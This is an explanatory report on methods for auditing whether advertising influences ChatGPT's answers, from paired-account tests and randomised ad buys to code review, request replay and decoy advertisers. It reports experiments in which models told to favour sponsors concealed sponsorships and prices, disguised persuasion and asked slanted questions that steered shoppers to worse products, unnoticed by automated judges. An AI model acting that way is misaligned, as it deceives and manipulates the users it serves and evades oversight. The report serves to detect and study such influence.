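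Between 67 and 88 per cent of people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but many didn't think of them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Some people mistook the advertisers' links for references. With GPT-4o, participants rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads. An automated judge, by contrast, gave a smaller model lower marks when it inserted ads.

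One participant asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and reported that the answer was no. Asking a chatbot about its advertising therefore cannot replace an audit.

Each group had only about 30 people, so the measured differences in ratings are imprecise. Tang and colleagues also put an ad in every reply that was even remotely relevant to one, which is probably more than a commercial service would risk. Rarer ads might annoy people less and be harder to notice.

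### Influence through the assistant's questions

An assistant can also favour a sponsor by asking the user a question that leaves out a rival product's strength. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives the example of two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, but its rival is better in another respect. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A shopper who cares most about the rival's strength can truthfully answer "comfort", and gets the sponsored pair. Nothing in the conversation shows that the rival would have suited them better.

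Li tested whether one model's questions could steer a second model towards recommending a sponsored product. The shoppers were simulated, with preferences fixed in advance, and the second model was not told which product was sponsored. Across 40 cases, it recommended the sponsored product 40 per cent of the time after a neutral question. The rate was the same when the first model was told only that the platform would benefit from selling a particular product. It rose to 70 per cent when Li told the first model to ask about the sponsor's main strength and leave out its rival's. Compared with neutral questions, the slanted questions gave the shopper a worse product in 12 cases and a better one in none.

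The mild instruction had no effect here, whereas a mild instruction changed most models' recommendations in the flight experiment. That is slightly reassuring, but the test was very small, used one simple template for every case and involved no real shoppers. It therefore shows only that this kind of influence is possible, not how common it is.

Checking only the final recommendation could miss the bias that slanted questions introduce. An automated judge reviewed 20 such conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, although five were clearly poor choices for that shopper. The judge caught the problem when Li asked it whether the question had covered the real trade-off between the products. An auditor inspecting the ranking code would find nothing wrong, because the bias was already in the user's answer.

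### Detecting inserted ads and slanted answers

Software can detect ads in an answer fairly well when they were inserted into finished text. In *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024) built an early collection of such ads by having a model add them to real answers from AI search engines. Researchers can use these examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

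Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested seven classifiers on a larger collection. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents found by a search. To imitate an advertiser trying to avoid detection, they varied the style of the ads and the models that wrote them. Their best classifier, which labels each fragment of text separately, caught at least 98.8 per cent of the ads in every test. Several others did much worse. One that judges pairs of sentences caught 93 per cent of the original ads but only 59 per cent when newer models wrote subtle ads that gave practical reasons to buy.

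Even the best classifier would raise mostly false alarms if ads were rare. Its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 10 of the 4,316 answers without ads (0.2 per cent). If one answer in 1,000 contained a hidden ad, then among 100,000 answers it would find nearly all of the 100 ads but also flag around 220 answers without ads, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

Slanted framing is harder to detect. Heineking and colleagues added their ads after a model had finished the answer, and did not test answers that were biased throughout. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tried to detect ten kinds of hidden agenda, including commercial manipulation. They made the agendas fairly obvious to give the detectors a good chance. Ordinary classifiers still did badly when an agenda appeared in a new context. For several kinds, their F1 score, which runs from 0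 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, fell below 0.15. The classifiers also flagged harmless answers that used similar words. Using language models as judges did not solve the problem, even when the models were more capable.

A shortage of good training examples is probably not the only reason classifiers miss subtle influence. An inserted ad appears in the text, but a classifier reading a single answer has no baseline to show that an alternative was left out. Most of the subtler forms in Qiu and Mei's four tiers of influence show up only against such a baseline. Qiu and Mei also point out that most existing quality measures catch false statements but miss omissions.

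### What an audit should measure

An auditor could use seven measures from these experiments to compare answers with and without a commercial factor. The gaps in the table come from models told to favour a sponsor. An accidental slant in a deployed assistant would probably be smaller, so a test that can detect only gaps this large would be too weak. The auditor should choose the main measures before seeing any answers, because with seven measures and many companies, some differences will appear by chance.

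| Measure | What to record | What the experiments found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mention | Whether the company appears, and whether the user asked about it | Grok 4.1 Fast always raised the sponsored flight when the user had chosen another (Wu and colleagues) |
| Rank | The order of the options, and which one the assistant recommends | Order alone had little effect on readers' choices (Salvi and colleagues) |
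| Price disclosure | Whether the answer gives the price of every option | Models concealed the price in 21% of answers that raised a sponsored flight (Wu and colleagues) |
| Length | Words about each option | 67 more words about a sponsored book, or 29 when the model hid its persuasion (Salvi and colleagues) |
| Hedging | Caveats and warnings about each option | Models hedged about other books 55 points more often, or 38 when hiding it (Salvi and colleagues) |
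| Omission | Missing alternatives, flaws, sponsorships or advice not to buy | Models concealed the sponsorship in 65% of answers that raised a sponsored flight (Wu and colleagues) |
| Questions asked | Which features the assistant asks about, and which it leaves out | One-sided questions raised sponsored recommendations from 40% to 70% (Li) |

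## Testing answers from outside the company

Anyone with a ChatGPT account can ask it questions, save the answers and note which ads appear below them. Outside tests rely on this kind of evidence, so OpenAI doesn't decide what testers examine. Marketing firms already collect hundreds of thousands of answers to learn how ChatGPT presents their clients.

### How often ChatGPT names the advertiser

On 23 July 2026 one of those firms, SE Ranking, collected ChatGPT's answers to 50,006 commercial questions in the United States. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that 12,974 of the answers, or 25.94 per cent, had an ad below them. ChatGPT named the advertiser in 4.44 per cent of the answers with ads and cited the advertiser's website in 3.63 per cent. Deda advised companies not to expect spending on ads to improve their visibility in the answers. SE Ranking sells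 search-marketing tools, including ones that track how visible a company is to AI assistants, so it benefits if businesses believe they can't get into the answers just by buying ads. Search Engine Land's *Study*, an article about the same data, also concluded that buying an ad doesn't seem to make ChatGPT much more likely to mention a brand.

The data can't support that conclusion, because nobody knows how often ChatGPT would have named the same companies if they hadn't advertised. If it would have named them in 3 per cent of these answers, they gained roughly 190 mentions by advertising, but if it would have named them in 6 per cent, they lost about 200.

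A low figure is also to be expected given how ChatGPT places ads. By SE Ranking's measure, 14.35 per cent of the ads were no more closely related to the question than an ad picked at random. For example, ChatGPT showed an ad for a Texas electricity supplier under a question about subscribing to a newspaper, where even an assistant that favoured its advertisers would have found it hard to mention the supplier in its answer. Companies may also prefer to buy ads on subjects where ChatGPT doesn't already recommend them.

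A high figure wouldn't have proved influence either, because the answer helps to determine which ad appears. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026), a study of how advertisers can improve their ads' ranking, gives the example of a user who asked ChatGPT how to build muscle. The answer discussed protein, and the ad below it was for high-protein meals from HelloFresh. If the answer had named HelloFresh, the mention might have led to the ad rather than resulted from it.

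### Ads on health questions

Promises about where ads appear are much easier to check, because the tester needs only the question and the ad. OpenAI originally ruled out ads near health topics, and its help page now rules them out near "personal health". SE Ranking found ads on 28.69 per cent of its healthcare questions, or roughly 700 of about 2,500, compared with 2.64 per cent when it put the same questions to Google's AI Mode.

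That would be hard to reconcile with the original wording, but it may be consistent with the current one. Deda doesn't list the healthcare questions, but all of them were commercial, and a question about the best electric toothbrush, for example, isn't a conversation about someone's illness. The firm's category labels can be misleading. Ads appeared on 28.76 per cent of the "News & Politics" questions, but many of those questions were about newspaper and newsletter subscriptions, which have little to do with politics.

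By August, OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). A tester should therefore save the rules along with the ads and judge each ad by the wording in force on the day it appeared.

NYU Stern asks how ChatGPT could reliably recognise a sensitive topic among the billions of personal questions people send it. A tester has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. One solution is to have doctors write and classify the questions before anyone sees the ads. They might count "Which vitamin D brand is cheapest?" as ordinary shopping, and "My blood test shows low vitamin D, what should I take?" as personal health. A single ad under a question of the personal kind would break the promise. If 3,000 such questions drew no ads at all, the tester could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate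 for questions like these was below about 0.1 per cent. (When something never happens in *n* independent tries, the upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/*n*.)

A single answer can almost never settle whether advertising influenced it, so tests of answer independence have to compare many answers.

### Companies that models already favour

Models favour some companies over others even when there is no sign that anyone paid. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, measured such preferences in 16 open-weight models, using 1.9 billion data points that covered politicians and countries as well as companies. They had another model write sentences that contained enough evidence for a verdict, for example on whether a company had broken a regulation or made a good product. Then they inserted the names of 1,200 companies in turn. The tested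 models' verdicts often changed with the name, although the evidence stayed the same.

The researchers measured how far each company's name moved the verdicts from the average for all companies, in standard deviations. Google scored +0.82, Microsoft +0.69 and Coca-Cola +0.64. Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, scored −0.59. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that the models learned at least some of these preferences from their training data.

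The study's scores can't be used to correct a test of ChatGPT, because it didn't include the GPT models behind ChatGPT and the models it did include were choosing labels, not advising shoppers. But it would be surprising if ChatGPT had no such preferences. Many large advertisers are also well known, so these preferences would cause the same confounding as in the newspaper studies. Researchers can address it in a similar way, by measuring what happens to the answers when the advertising changes.

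### Comparing accounts with and without ads

A paired test puts the same question to an assistant under two conditions that differ only in the commercial factor. OpenAI's own settings offer a cheap way to do this, since free users can turn ads off and Plus and Pro subscribers don't get them. An auditor could run the test like this:

1. Open 60 free accounts with the same country, language and type of device. Pick half at random and make them ads-free. Add a group of Plus accounts.
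2. Turn off memory and the use of past chats on all of them, and start a new chat for each question.
3. Write the questions, and the list of companies to look for, before collecting any answers.
4. Send each question to every group at about the same time, then send a follow-up question in the same chat.
5. Halfway through, swap the two groups of free accounts, so that each account spends time both with and without ads.
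6. Score the answers without knowing which group they came from.

The follow-up question is there because an ad's text is more likely to affect the next reply than the one above it.

Because of the HelloFresh problem, the auditor has to list the companies before looking at which ads appeared. An auditor who started from the ads would count how often each answer named the advertiser. If ChatGPT's answers help to select the ads, that count would show more overlap in the accounts with ads even if no ad had influenced an answer.

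Differences in the model or its tools are the most serious confounder. OpenAI says ads-free accounts have lower message limits and may lose tools such as image generation and deep research. The auditor should use questions that need none of these tools, stay well below the limits in case reaching one changes which model replies, and record whether each answer drew on a web search. Plus accounts are harder to match because a subscriber may get a different model by default. If the auditor can't select the same model in every group, the Plus answers are useful only as background. Temporary Chats have no ads, but they also work without memory, so they should be compared only with chats where memory is off.

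The results can also depend on who appears to own the account. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a study by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, who created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and races. They ran more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Accounts that seemed poorer were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2 per cent for each additional $1,000 of household income, so an extra $50,000 cut them by more than half. The study found no significant relationship with race, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

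Three of the researchers also wrote a Brookings Institution article on who sees ChatGPT's ads, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026). Their research didn't test whether ads change the answers. But models also recommend different products to users who seem rich, so an auditor could easily mistake an effect of income for an effect of advertising if the accounts with ads seemed to belong to poorer people than the accounts without ads.

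A single phrase about the user can change a model's judgment of an ad. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o rated how relevant an ad was to a search, ten times for each pair. It rated an ad for engineering jobs "bad" seven times out of ten when the search referred to a woman, and never when it referred to a man. The researchers chose to show cases with large differences, so this one isn't typical. Still, the test accounts should have identical profiles, or profiles assigned at random.

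Answers vary randomly even when everything else matches. An auditor can measure this variation by comparing the answers given to two groups of accounts with the same settings. If those groups differ as much as the groups with and without ads do, the test gives no evidence that advertising affects the answers.

### Buying ads and switching them at random

The account comparison mainly tests whether showing an ad changes the answers around it. To test whether ChatGPT treats a company better because it buys ads, an auditor can randomise the ad purchases.

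The auditor recruits companies willing to lend their ad campaigns, or buys ads for them. Each week, a coin toss decides whether a company's ads run. Test accounts ask the same questions every week, and the auditor counts how often ChatGPT recommends the company when its ads are on and when they are off. The companies' fame and quality can't explain a difference, because they don't affect the coin toss.

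SE Ranking's own experience as an advertiser suggests that this is practical. Over about two weeks, its three campaigns with 48 ads got more than 97,000 views and 1,263 clicks. These were ordinary marketing campaigns with no random switching, so they can't show whether the ads affected ChatGPT's answers. The two largest groups of ads got about half of the views, and some others barely ran. Advertisers also can't see which conversations their ads appeared in. The auditor therefore has to use its own accounts to confirm that the ads appear in the weeks when they are on, since a test of ads that nobody saw would find no effect.

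Advertisers can improve their ads' chances of being shown by writing "context hints", which describe who might want the product and when. Zhang and colleagues ranked ads for the same question with and without hints, keeping the rival ads unchanged, and the hints moved an ad up by an average of 0.56 to 1.16 places, depending on the dataset. They used their own ranking systems, not OpenAI's. An auditor should still write good hints, then keep the hints, bids and budget unchanged throughout the test.

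Several things could still mislead the auditor:

- OpenAI may update the model during the test. Switching different companies on in different weeks keeps an update from lining up with the ads.
- Ads bring customers, who write reviews that ChatGPT may later find in a web search. This is a real effect of advertising, but it doesn't mean OpenAI favours its advertisers. The auditor can leave a gap between periods and repeat the questions with search turned off.
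- A company may run a sale or a television campaign at the same time. It should agree to hold its other marketing steady.
- The ads may not reach the test accounts. The accounts should be in the region the campaign targets, with memory off and a new chat for each question.

Because of random variation, the auditor needs many companies as well as many questions. If 40 companies each advertised for 6 of the 12 weeks, the auditor would have 240 company-weeks with ads and 240 without. About 31 questions per company per week would give 7,400 answers in each condition.

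Real people would see these ads, so the products have to be genuine and the claims accurate. A test lasting a few months also can't show whether ChatGPT favours companies that have advertised for years.

### Following ads from country to country

OpenAI launched ads in some countries before others, so auditors can also ask the same questions in many countries before and after ads arrive. They can then analyze the answers with the difference-in-differences method that researchers used to study newspapers in China.

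Suppose ChatGPT named a fixed list of advertisers in 5.0 per cent of its answers in France before ads launched there and 6.2 per cent afterwards, while the figure in a country without ads rose from 5.1 to 6.0 per cent over the same months. The estimated effect of the ads would be 1.2 minus 0.9, or 0.3 percentage points.

The auditor needs to know when ads actually started, and the date an ad first appears on test accounts in each country is a better guide than the announcement. OpenAI announced its European expansion on 18 August, but ads had still not started on 21 August, when Euronews published *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026). According to Kitson's *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries* (2026), brands could at first buy ads only through partners or OpenAI's advertising team, so there may have been few ads for some time after the official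 start.

Some confounders, such as Christmas shopping, a local shop's bankruptcy or a new search partner, could change the answers in one country and not another. Auditors can choose several neighbouring countries with the same language and check that their answers were moving in parallel before the launch. They should also use accounts that are really in each country, because a disguised internet connection may not hide a user's location from ChatGPT. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, ads were not personalised at first, so finding no effect there wouldn't rule out an effect from personalised ads elsewhere.

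The timing of a change in a chatbot's answers is weak evidence, on its own, that advertising caused it. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* reports that the visibility of the marketing agency's clients in ChatGPT began shifting on 1 December 2025, which the agency called a "smoking gun". But OpenAI updates its models for many reasons, and no country had ads in December, so the shift could not be compared between countries with and without ads.

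The main obstacle is that nobody can collect last year's answers now. OpenAI had extended ads to 89 countries by 21 October, and auditors can compare answers from before and after ads in those countries only if someone saved the earlier ones. Marketing firms may have done so. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* describes a collection of more than 401,000 prompts run between 21 May and 8 June. Archives like this would be valuable if they include countries where ads arrived after the collection. Auditors could also start collecting answers now in countries that still have no ads.

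### How many questions a test needs

A small test can easily miss a real effect. The detectable effect is the smallest change that a test of a given size would probably find. To work out how many questions a test needs, auditors usually accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and ask for an 80 per cent chance (called power) of detecting the effect if it exists. For two separate groups of answers, the standard approximation is:

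$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of independent prompts in each group, or arm. *p*<sub>1</sub> is the share of answers that name the company when the ads are absent, and *p*<sub>2</sub> is the share when they are present. The two *z* values, taken from the normal distribution, are 1.96 for a 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 for 80 per cent power, so the squared term is about 7.85.

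SE Ranking's 4.44 per cent can stand in for *p*<sub>1</sub>, although it isn't a true baseline because ads were present. To detect a rise to 5.44 per cent:

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0424 + 0.0514)}{0.01^2} \approx 7{,}400$$

The difference between the two rates is squared, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of prompts.

| Rise to detect, from 4.44% | Prompts in each arm |
| --- | --- |
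| 5 points | 400 |
| 2 points | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 7,400 |
| 0.5 points | 28,000 |
| 0.1 points | 673,000 |

Evertune ran 401,000 prompts in under three weeks, so an outsider could probably manage all of these except perhaps the last. The number of prompts needed also depends on how often ChatGPT already recommends the company. If it does so 30 per cent of the time, detecting a one-percentage-point rise takes about 33,000 prompts in each arm.

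Using the same prompts in both arms can reduce these numbers, because it removes the variation that arises when some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a mention. If the results for the same prompt in the two arms have a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs about half as many prompts. The prompts still have to differ from each other, because an auditor who asked one question 7,400 times would mainly learn about that question.

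Another problem with the account comparison is that many questions draw no ad. If ads appear under 26 per cent of the answers and raise mentions by one percentage point there, the average rise across all answers is 0.26 points. Detecting that takes about 100,000 prompts in each arm. The auditor can't discard the prompts that drew no ad, because the answer may have affected whether one appeared. Choosing questions that usually draw ads is better. In Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*, ads appeared on 72 per cent of answers to questions with phrases such as "where to buy" or "under $300". At that rate, and with the same baseline, about 14,000 prompts in each arm would be enough.

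### Many prompts about the same brand

The formula assumes that each prompt provides independent evidence. But if ChatGPT starts favouring Booking.com, it will probably do so in answers about Rome and Paris alike, and 100 questions about hotels won't be worth 100 independent ones. Statisticians call this clustering. The usual correction multiplies the sample by a design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

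Here *m* is the number of prompts per brand, and *ρ* measures how similar the results for the same brand are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). With 10 prompts per brand and a *ρ* of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, which raises the number of prompts from 7,400 to about 10,700, spread over about 1,070 brands.

SE Ranking found 1,159 advertisers, so that is just about possible, but the ads were spread very unevenly among them. BestMoney, a comparison site, accounted for at least 13.56 per cent of all the ads, and the meal company Hungryroot for 79.92 per cent of those in food and drink. If BestMoney had the same share of an auditor's sample, and *ρ* were again 0.05, the results could never be more precise than those from about 1,100 independent prompts, however many prompts the auditor ran. The auditor should therefore cap the number of prompts per brand and enlarge the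 sample by adding brands.

Auditors have to estimate *ρ* from a pilot study, and its value depends on the design. When a test compares each company with its ads on and off, the company's usual popularity cancels out, so *ρ* depends on how much the ads' effect varies between companies. Zhang and colleagues allowed for a similar problem by clustering their results by ad, and auditors should cluster by brand when they calculate the uncertainty.

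### Reporting a result of no difference

Suppose an auditor runs 7,400 independent prompts in each arm, and ChatGPT names the companies in 4.44 per cent of answers without ads and 4.50 per cent with them. Chance could easily produce that difference of 0.06 percentage points, but so could a small real effect.

The auditor should report the range of effects that fit the data. The standard error of the difference is

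$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0444 \times 0.9556 + 0.0450 \times 0.9550}{7{,}400}} \approx 0.0034$$

or 0.34 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, so it runs from −0.61 to +0.73 points. The auditor can then write that, for these questions and companies, ads raised mentions by at most about 0.7 points. If the company had claimed beforehand that the effect was under one point, this result would support the claim.

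If the auditor had run only 1,000 prompts in each arm, the interval would have extended to about 1.9 points, and the same small difference would not have supported any conclusion. With 7,400 prompts and a design effect of 1.45, the upper limit would be 0.86 points instead of 0.73.

This limit applies only to what the auditor measured. An auditor who counted only mentions could have missed changes in how favorably ChatGPT's answers described the advertisers or how often they advised people not to buy. Each of those measures needs its own interval.

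### Terms of service and access for researchers

OpenAI's terms of use have long barred people from extracting ChatGPT's output automatically or bypassing its rate limits, so an auditor who runs dozens of simulated accounts may well break the terms. Developers can send automated questions through OpenAI's paid programming interface, but it doesn't show ads or reproduce everything in the ChatGPT app, so it can't replace tests with ordinary accounts.

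In the United States, breaking a website's terms isn't necessarily a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court ruled that researchers would not violate the main anti-hacking law merely by breaching job sites' terms when they used fake accounts to test for discrimination. But a company can close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads from volunteers, saying it was protecting users' privacy.

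Simulated accounts are also hard to run well. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of ads shown to minors on TikTok, describes the effort needed to avoid bans, simulate a location and watch the accounts continuously. The researchers limited their main data collection to four topics, one location and ten days. They warned that new accounts may not reflect what people see after years of use. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), another TikTok ad audit, used the price of the device as a stand-in for the user's income, so an auditor may have to buy several kinds of phone. Volunteers could provide older accounts with real histories, but their chats are private and their histories all differ.

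The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines. Those services must also publish an archive of their ads showing who paid for each one, though not how much. These rules apply only to services the European Commission has designated, so their value for testing ChatGPT's answers depends on how much of ChatGPT a designation covers.

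OpenAI could make testing easier by promising not to ban or sue researchers who follow agreed rules. It shouldn't ask for a list of their accounts in advance, because it could then treat those accounts differently. The researchers could leave the list with a third party and disclose it after the test.

### A slant that every account shares

The main problem with outside tests, which better access wouldn't solve, is that all three designs compare answers from accounts that may be using the same model. If training has changed that model for everyone, the answers on both sides of the comparison change together.

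Suppose OpenAI trained a model partly on which conversations led to sales through ads, and Northbed, the invented mattress company, advertised heavily. If the training raised the model's chance of recommending Northbed from 24 to 30 per cent, the increase would appear both in accounts with ads and in accounts without them. ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get the same slant if they used the same model.

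If *b* is the original rate, *s* is the change from training and *a* is the immediate effect of showing an ad, the paired test measures

$$(b + s + a) - (b + s) = a$$

The change from training cancels out, so when *a* is zero, the auditor finds no difference even though *s* is six points. Testing a million prompts would make the estimate of *a* more precise but would provide no more information about *s*.

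Switching Northbed's ads off for a week wouldn't help, because the model would keep what it had learned. Comparing countries wouldn't help either, unless OpenAI served them different models. Another company's assistant is a poor baseline, since it may recommend other mattresses for reasons unrelated to advertising. An older version of ChatGPT would be somewhat better if it were still available, although OpenAI changes much else between versions. To isolate *s*, a tester would need a second model trained without the sales data, which an ordinary account can't provide.

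## Inspecting the system that produces answers and selects ads

An auditor working inside OpenAI could read everything the model receives before it answers, including the parts users never see. That would settle some questions that outsiders can only investigate by comparing thousands of answers. But the auditor would first need to know how ChatGPT chooses its ads and where that process connects to the system that writes answers.

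### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI described its ad system in October in a post called *Rethinking the ad stack around a new user journey*, which appears on OpenAI's *Engineering* page. According to EconoTimes, the system works roughly like this:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning), and uses them to search an index for ads that might fit.
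2. A language model, post-trained for the job, interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Other software checks each candidate's eligibility, relevance and engagement, applies targeting and policy rules, manages budgets and removes duplicates.
4. An auction sets the placement and the price.
5. A last check can drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late to display.
6. A different model writes a neutral introduction to the ad, which appears below the answer.

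According to Osmundson, the language model runs the auction, but EconoTimes reports that a separate auction tool decides the placement and price. Both could be right if the model calls the auction as a tool. The difference matters to an auditor because a fixed auction rule would produce the same winner every time it was rerun, while a model might not. In one version of its help page for advertisers, OpenAI calls the process a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a standard second-price auction, the winner pays only about what it needed to beat the runner-up. The November version of the page omits that description, so an auditor should read the auction's code.

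The ad system combines information from the user's chats with information from advertisers, such as bids, budgets and ad text. The system that writes the answers should not receive the advertisers' information or anything the ad system calculates from it, such as which ad a user will probably click.

Advertisers' information enters the system through several channels, and the auditor needs a complete list. Businesses can use OpenAI's own Ads Manager. Criteo, Kargo and other advertising firms send budgets, bids and ads through a shared programming interface, according to an interview in aiadeconomy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*. Advertisers can also use software from Magnite and PubMatic, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

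The ad system might influence the chat model's answers in at least two ways. First, both systems can read a user's memories, so if the ad system could also write to them, it could affect later answers. OpenAI says that viewing, hiding or clicking an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. Second, if the app saved the introduction to an ad as part of the conversation, the chat model would read it before writing its next reply.

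An auditor would have to check both the chat model and the software that assembles its input, because ads could influence an answer through either.

### What should stay the same when the ads change

Computer security researchers have a name, noninterference, for the property that changing one set of data has no effect on some output. Here it means that changing any advertiser's data leaves the probability of every possible answer unchanged:

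$$P(y \mid x, a) = P(y \mid x, a')$$

In this equation *y* is an answer, and *a* and *a′* are any two versions of the advertisers' data, such as one with a company's campaigns and one without. Everything that may legitimately affect the answer belongs in *x*, including the user's messages and settings, the web as it stood at the time, and the model's weights. The pages that ChatGPT retrieved don't belong in *x*, because advertising might have affected which ones it chose.

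Because the weights are part of *x*, the equation could hold even for a model that learned to favour advertisers during training, a bias that outside tests also miss.

ChatGPT may use a business's product feed in its answers whether or not the business advertises. The feed therefore belongs in *x*, and the fact that the business buys ads belongs in *a*.

OpenAI discloses one exception, the "Ask ChatGPT" button. When a user presses it, the ad's text moves from *a* to *x*, so the answer should change, but the advertiser's bid and spending should still make no difference. Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's advertising business, compared the button to pasting a link into the chat, according to Stellar Moments' *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a summary of an OpenAI podcast. An auditor could test that comparison by using the button in some chats and pasting the same material into others.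 If ChatGPT's answers were more favorable to the company when the button was used, the button would be passing on more than the ad.

### Reviewing the code, permissions and logs

A code review can start from the model's input and work backwards. The auditor lists every program that adds text to the input or chooses the model, its tools or its settings, and checks what data each one reads. None of them should read advertising data, even indirectly through a table shared with the advertising system. The auditor also needs the history of configuration changes. Software companies often switch a feature on for a small share of users, so an instruction to favour advertisers might have reached 1 per cent of them for a week and left no trace in the current code.

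Permissions limit the damage if someone later changes the code. The service that writes answers should have no credentials for the ad database. The ad services need to read conversations, but they shouldn't be able to write to memories, system prompts or the search index. The auditor can test these limits by attempting each forbidden action and confirming that it fails.

Logs provide evidence of what the model received. OpenAI would have to record the complete input at the last step before it reaches the model, because an earlier log could miss text that another program added later. A program could then search every input for advertisers' text and campaign numbers, and report the matches without anyone reading private conversations. Sampling would be a weaker check. If an auditor found no leaks in a million randomly chosen inputs, the true rate could still be about 3 in a million, or 3,000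 leaks a day for a service that wrote a billion answers a day.

A text search also can't detect every kind of influence. If the search engine moved a company's web page from fourth place to first because the company advertised, the log would contain an ordinary web page and no ad text.

### Replaying a request

To catch that, the auditor can rerun a past request with the advertising data changed. Suppose a user asked for a mattress under $800 and ChatGPT recommended Northbed, the invented advertiser. The auditor restores the ad database, the search index and the user's memories as they were at the time of the request. The system then prepares the model's input twice, once with Northbed's campaigns in the database and once without.

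The auditor should compare the two inputs before generating any answers. If exactly the same text goes to the same model with the same settings, Northbed's campaigns can't have changed the probability of any answer to that request. If the inputs differ, the auditor has found a way the campaigns could influence answers and can trace it through the code. This comparison needs no statistics, which is the main advantage of inside access.

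Measuring how much the difference matters does need statistics, because the model picks its words partly at random. Suppose Northbed's chance of a recommendation is 33 per cent with its campaigns and 30 per cent without. If the auditor generates one answer each way, the chance that only one of them recommends Northbed is

$$0.33 \times 0.70 + 0.67 \times 0.30 = 43.2\%$$

But two answers from the version without campaigns would disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.30 × 0.70), so a single pair of answers that disagree is almost no evidence that campaigns affect the answers. If the answers were sampled independently, the auditor would need about 3,800 in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the three-point effect.

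The auditor can reduce the noise by reusing the same random numbers. To choose between options, the software draws a number between 0 and 1. In a simplified version with a single choice, it recommends Northbed when the draw falls below Northbed's probability:

| Random draw | Without Northbed's campaigns (30%) | With them (33%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | Northbed | Northbed |
| 0.31 | Another brand | Northbed |
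| 0.78 | Another brand | Another brand |

The answers in a pair now differ only when the draw falls between 0.30 and 0.33, which happens 3 per cent of the time, and every difference favours Northbed. About 270 pairs would give the auditor an 80 per cent chance of seeing at least six differences. If Northbed's campaigns had no systematic effect, six differences would all go in the same direction only once in 32 times.

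Real replies are harder to compare, because the model makes a separate draw for each fragment of text. Once one fragment differs, the model is continuing a different text, and the same draws no longer keep the two replies alike. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on what other requests the computer is processing at the same moment, can also make replies diverge. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open-weight model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different replies (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). After they rewrote the calculations so that other requests no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were identical, though the model ran more slowly. An auditor should therefore replay some requests unchanged to see how much the replies differ anyway.

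Besides deleting a company's campaigns, the auditor could swap Northbed's spending record with a rival's. If the advantage moved to the rival, the spending records would almost certainly be the cause.

A replay can also miss advertising's influence if it starts too late in the process. If OpenAI had saved only the final inputs, the auditor could rerun the model but not the search that came before it, and any influence on the search would already be in both versions. To make the search repeatable, OpenAI would need to keep dated copies of the index and the ad database, at least for a sample of requests.

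### Planting invented advertisers

An auditor could test whether advertising data reaches the chat model by entering a campaign for an invented company in the ad system. Companies that rent out mailing lists often do much the same, including a few decoy addresses to detect unauthorized use. Suppose the invented company is called Quillmere and sells cork pillows. Nobody outside the audit has any reason to mention Quillmere, so if the name turns up in the model's input when no user has shared the ad, advertising data has probably leaked. Using a different invented company for each channel would help show where the leak began.

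This test requires OpenAI's consent. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* bar advertisers from reverse engineering the ad system and reserve the company's right to refuse any campaign. A senior executive or the board could approve the test without telling the advertising and model teams. OpenAI could also restrict the campaigns to test accounts so that real users don't see ads for products they can't buy.

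MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now automatically modify an ad's headlines, translate its text and change its destination addresses. Because the ad's original wording may change, the auditor should search for several markers, such as the company's name, an unusual price and the campaign number.

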